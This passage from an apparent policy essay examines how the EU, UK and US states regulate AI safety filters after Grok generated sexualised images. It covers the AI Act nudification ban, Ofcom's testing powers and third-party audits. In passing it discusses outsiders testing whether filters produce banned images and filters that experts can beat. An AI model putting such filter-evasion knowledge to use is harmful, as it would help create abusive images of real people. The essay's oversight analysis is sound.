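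Other parts of the AI Act apply to whole AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, lists providers of AI systems alongside providers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based. This matters for a chatbot like Grok because its filter is part of the system people use.

### A ban that depends on the filter

A new ban in the AI Act deals with these images directly. It wasn't in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, after the Grok scandal. The ban took effect on 2 December.

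Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the EU ban covers two kinds of AI system. The first is made to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The second is made for another purpose, but such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The legality of a general image generator can therefore depend on its safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these safeguards.

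An outsider can test whether an outcome is reproducible. Reuters came close by running two batches almost two weeks apart. A tester in the EU could repeat each prompt several times from several accounts and report how many prompts produced banned images every time. Judging whether the safeguards are adequate is harder, because every filter misses something and a regulator has to decide how many misses to accept and how much user effort to allow for. A filter that fails on a direct request is much worse than one that takes an expert seven hours to beat.

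Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU one day after the ban took effect. That is too soon to tell much about how well the ban will work. More worryingly, 81 members of the European Parliament warned in the week before the ban that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has questioned Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach people through their platforms.

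Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed new provisions when it could have enforced the existing ones vigorously. That is a fair question about Grok on X, which the Commission could already investigate under the DSA. But the DSA's duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines. A small website that undresses people in photos has no such duty, but the ban also applies to it.

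### Powers in Britain

Ofcom can legally require companies to provide information. It sent binding requests to X the week after opening the case, and a company that fails to answer accurately and on time faces a fine. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for ignoring such a request, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks. A £30,000 fine might not persuade a much larger company to hand over damaging records, but the legal maximum is far higher.

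Section 100 of the Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom require a regulated service to run a test while the regulator watches remotely. Ofcom could choose harmless and harmful requests, have X put them through the live filter, and record which component blocked each one. This would answer the question the nine reporters couldn't, provided Ofcom also sent some of the requests from untraceable accounts to check that ordinary users get the same results.

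No similar power exists for AI models in general. A House of Commons committee concluded in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, that Britain has no statutory power of access to models. The AI Security Institute therefore needs a lab's consent for access, and Anthropic withheld it for Mythos 5.1. Britain can compel a test of a filter on a social network, but not of one that stops a standalone chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon.

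Any repair that Ofcom orders may also be limited to the UK. The act protects people in the UK and doesn't require a platform to restrict what people elsewhere see. X could comply by changing Grok's filter only for UK users, so a tester in Kenya or Canada would see no difference.

### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, require incident reports within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315,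 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

A filter matters under these laws if a developer relies on it to control a severe risk, as Anthropic does with its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Under SB 53, a developer that says it uses such a filter but doesn't can face a penalty. But California can't use the law to make the developer lower a threshold or retrain a classifier. The Illinois auditors will be better able to notice a weak filter, though how much they learn will depend on whether they test it or only read about it.

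None of this would have helped much with Grok's images. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sexualised images of thousands of people don't meet that definition, so the attorneys general who wrote to xAI had to rely on other laws. A legal scholar told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission could also act against unfair or deceptive practices, but action by the states was more likely.

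### Who should do the assessing?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists several ways that lawmakers and companies have proposed to involve outsiders: independent audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models against specific requirements, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside teams embedded in companies. Approval before release covers only the version that exists at the time, and the owner can change a filter's threshold the next morning. An embedded team can follow such changes, so it would be more useful for filters.

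The centre's researchers warn that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois audits could have the same weakness. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer whose framework ignores a risk can pass. The DSA already requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms, and X still left Grok out of three risk reports.

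*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues for laws like SB 53 on the grounds that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may entrench ineffective methods, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a way to verify their claims. The researchers acknowledge that California still needs better evaluators and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that handles emergencies, though neither move refutes their argument.

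The Grok case supports part of it. X didn't name the countries where its extra limits applied, so nobody outside could check them. If the law had required X to state where the limits applied, which images they covered and how often the filter failed in its own tests, nine reporters could have compared the product with those statements. The state would not have had to design the filter or choose its threshold. The case also supports the centre's warning, because X decided for itself what its risk reports should cover. A disclosure law works better if the regulator decides what companies must report.

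Martino Lena proposes something close to this for the EU. The AI Office would keep a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements, and each developer would have to explain what it decided and why. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. This is cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a less capable model. For a filter, the list could include the threshold, the languages tested and the number of false alarms the owner accepts.

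Such a list wouldn't force anyone to choose differently, and some of the answers would have to stay confidential because they would help attackers. People with enough access would also have to check the answers. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena. If the EU gave those teams a legal right to be there, their access, unlike METR's, wouldn't depend on a lab's consent.
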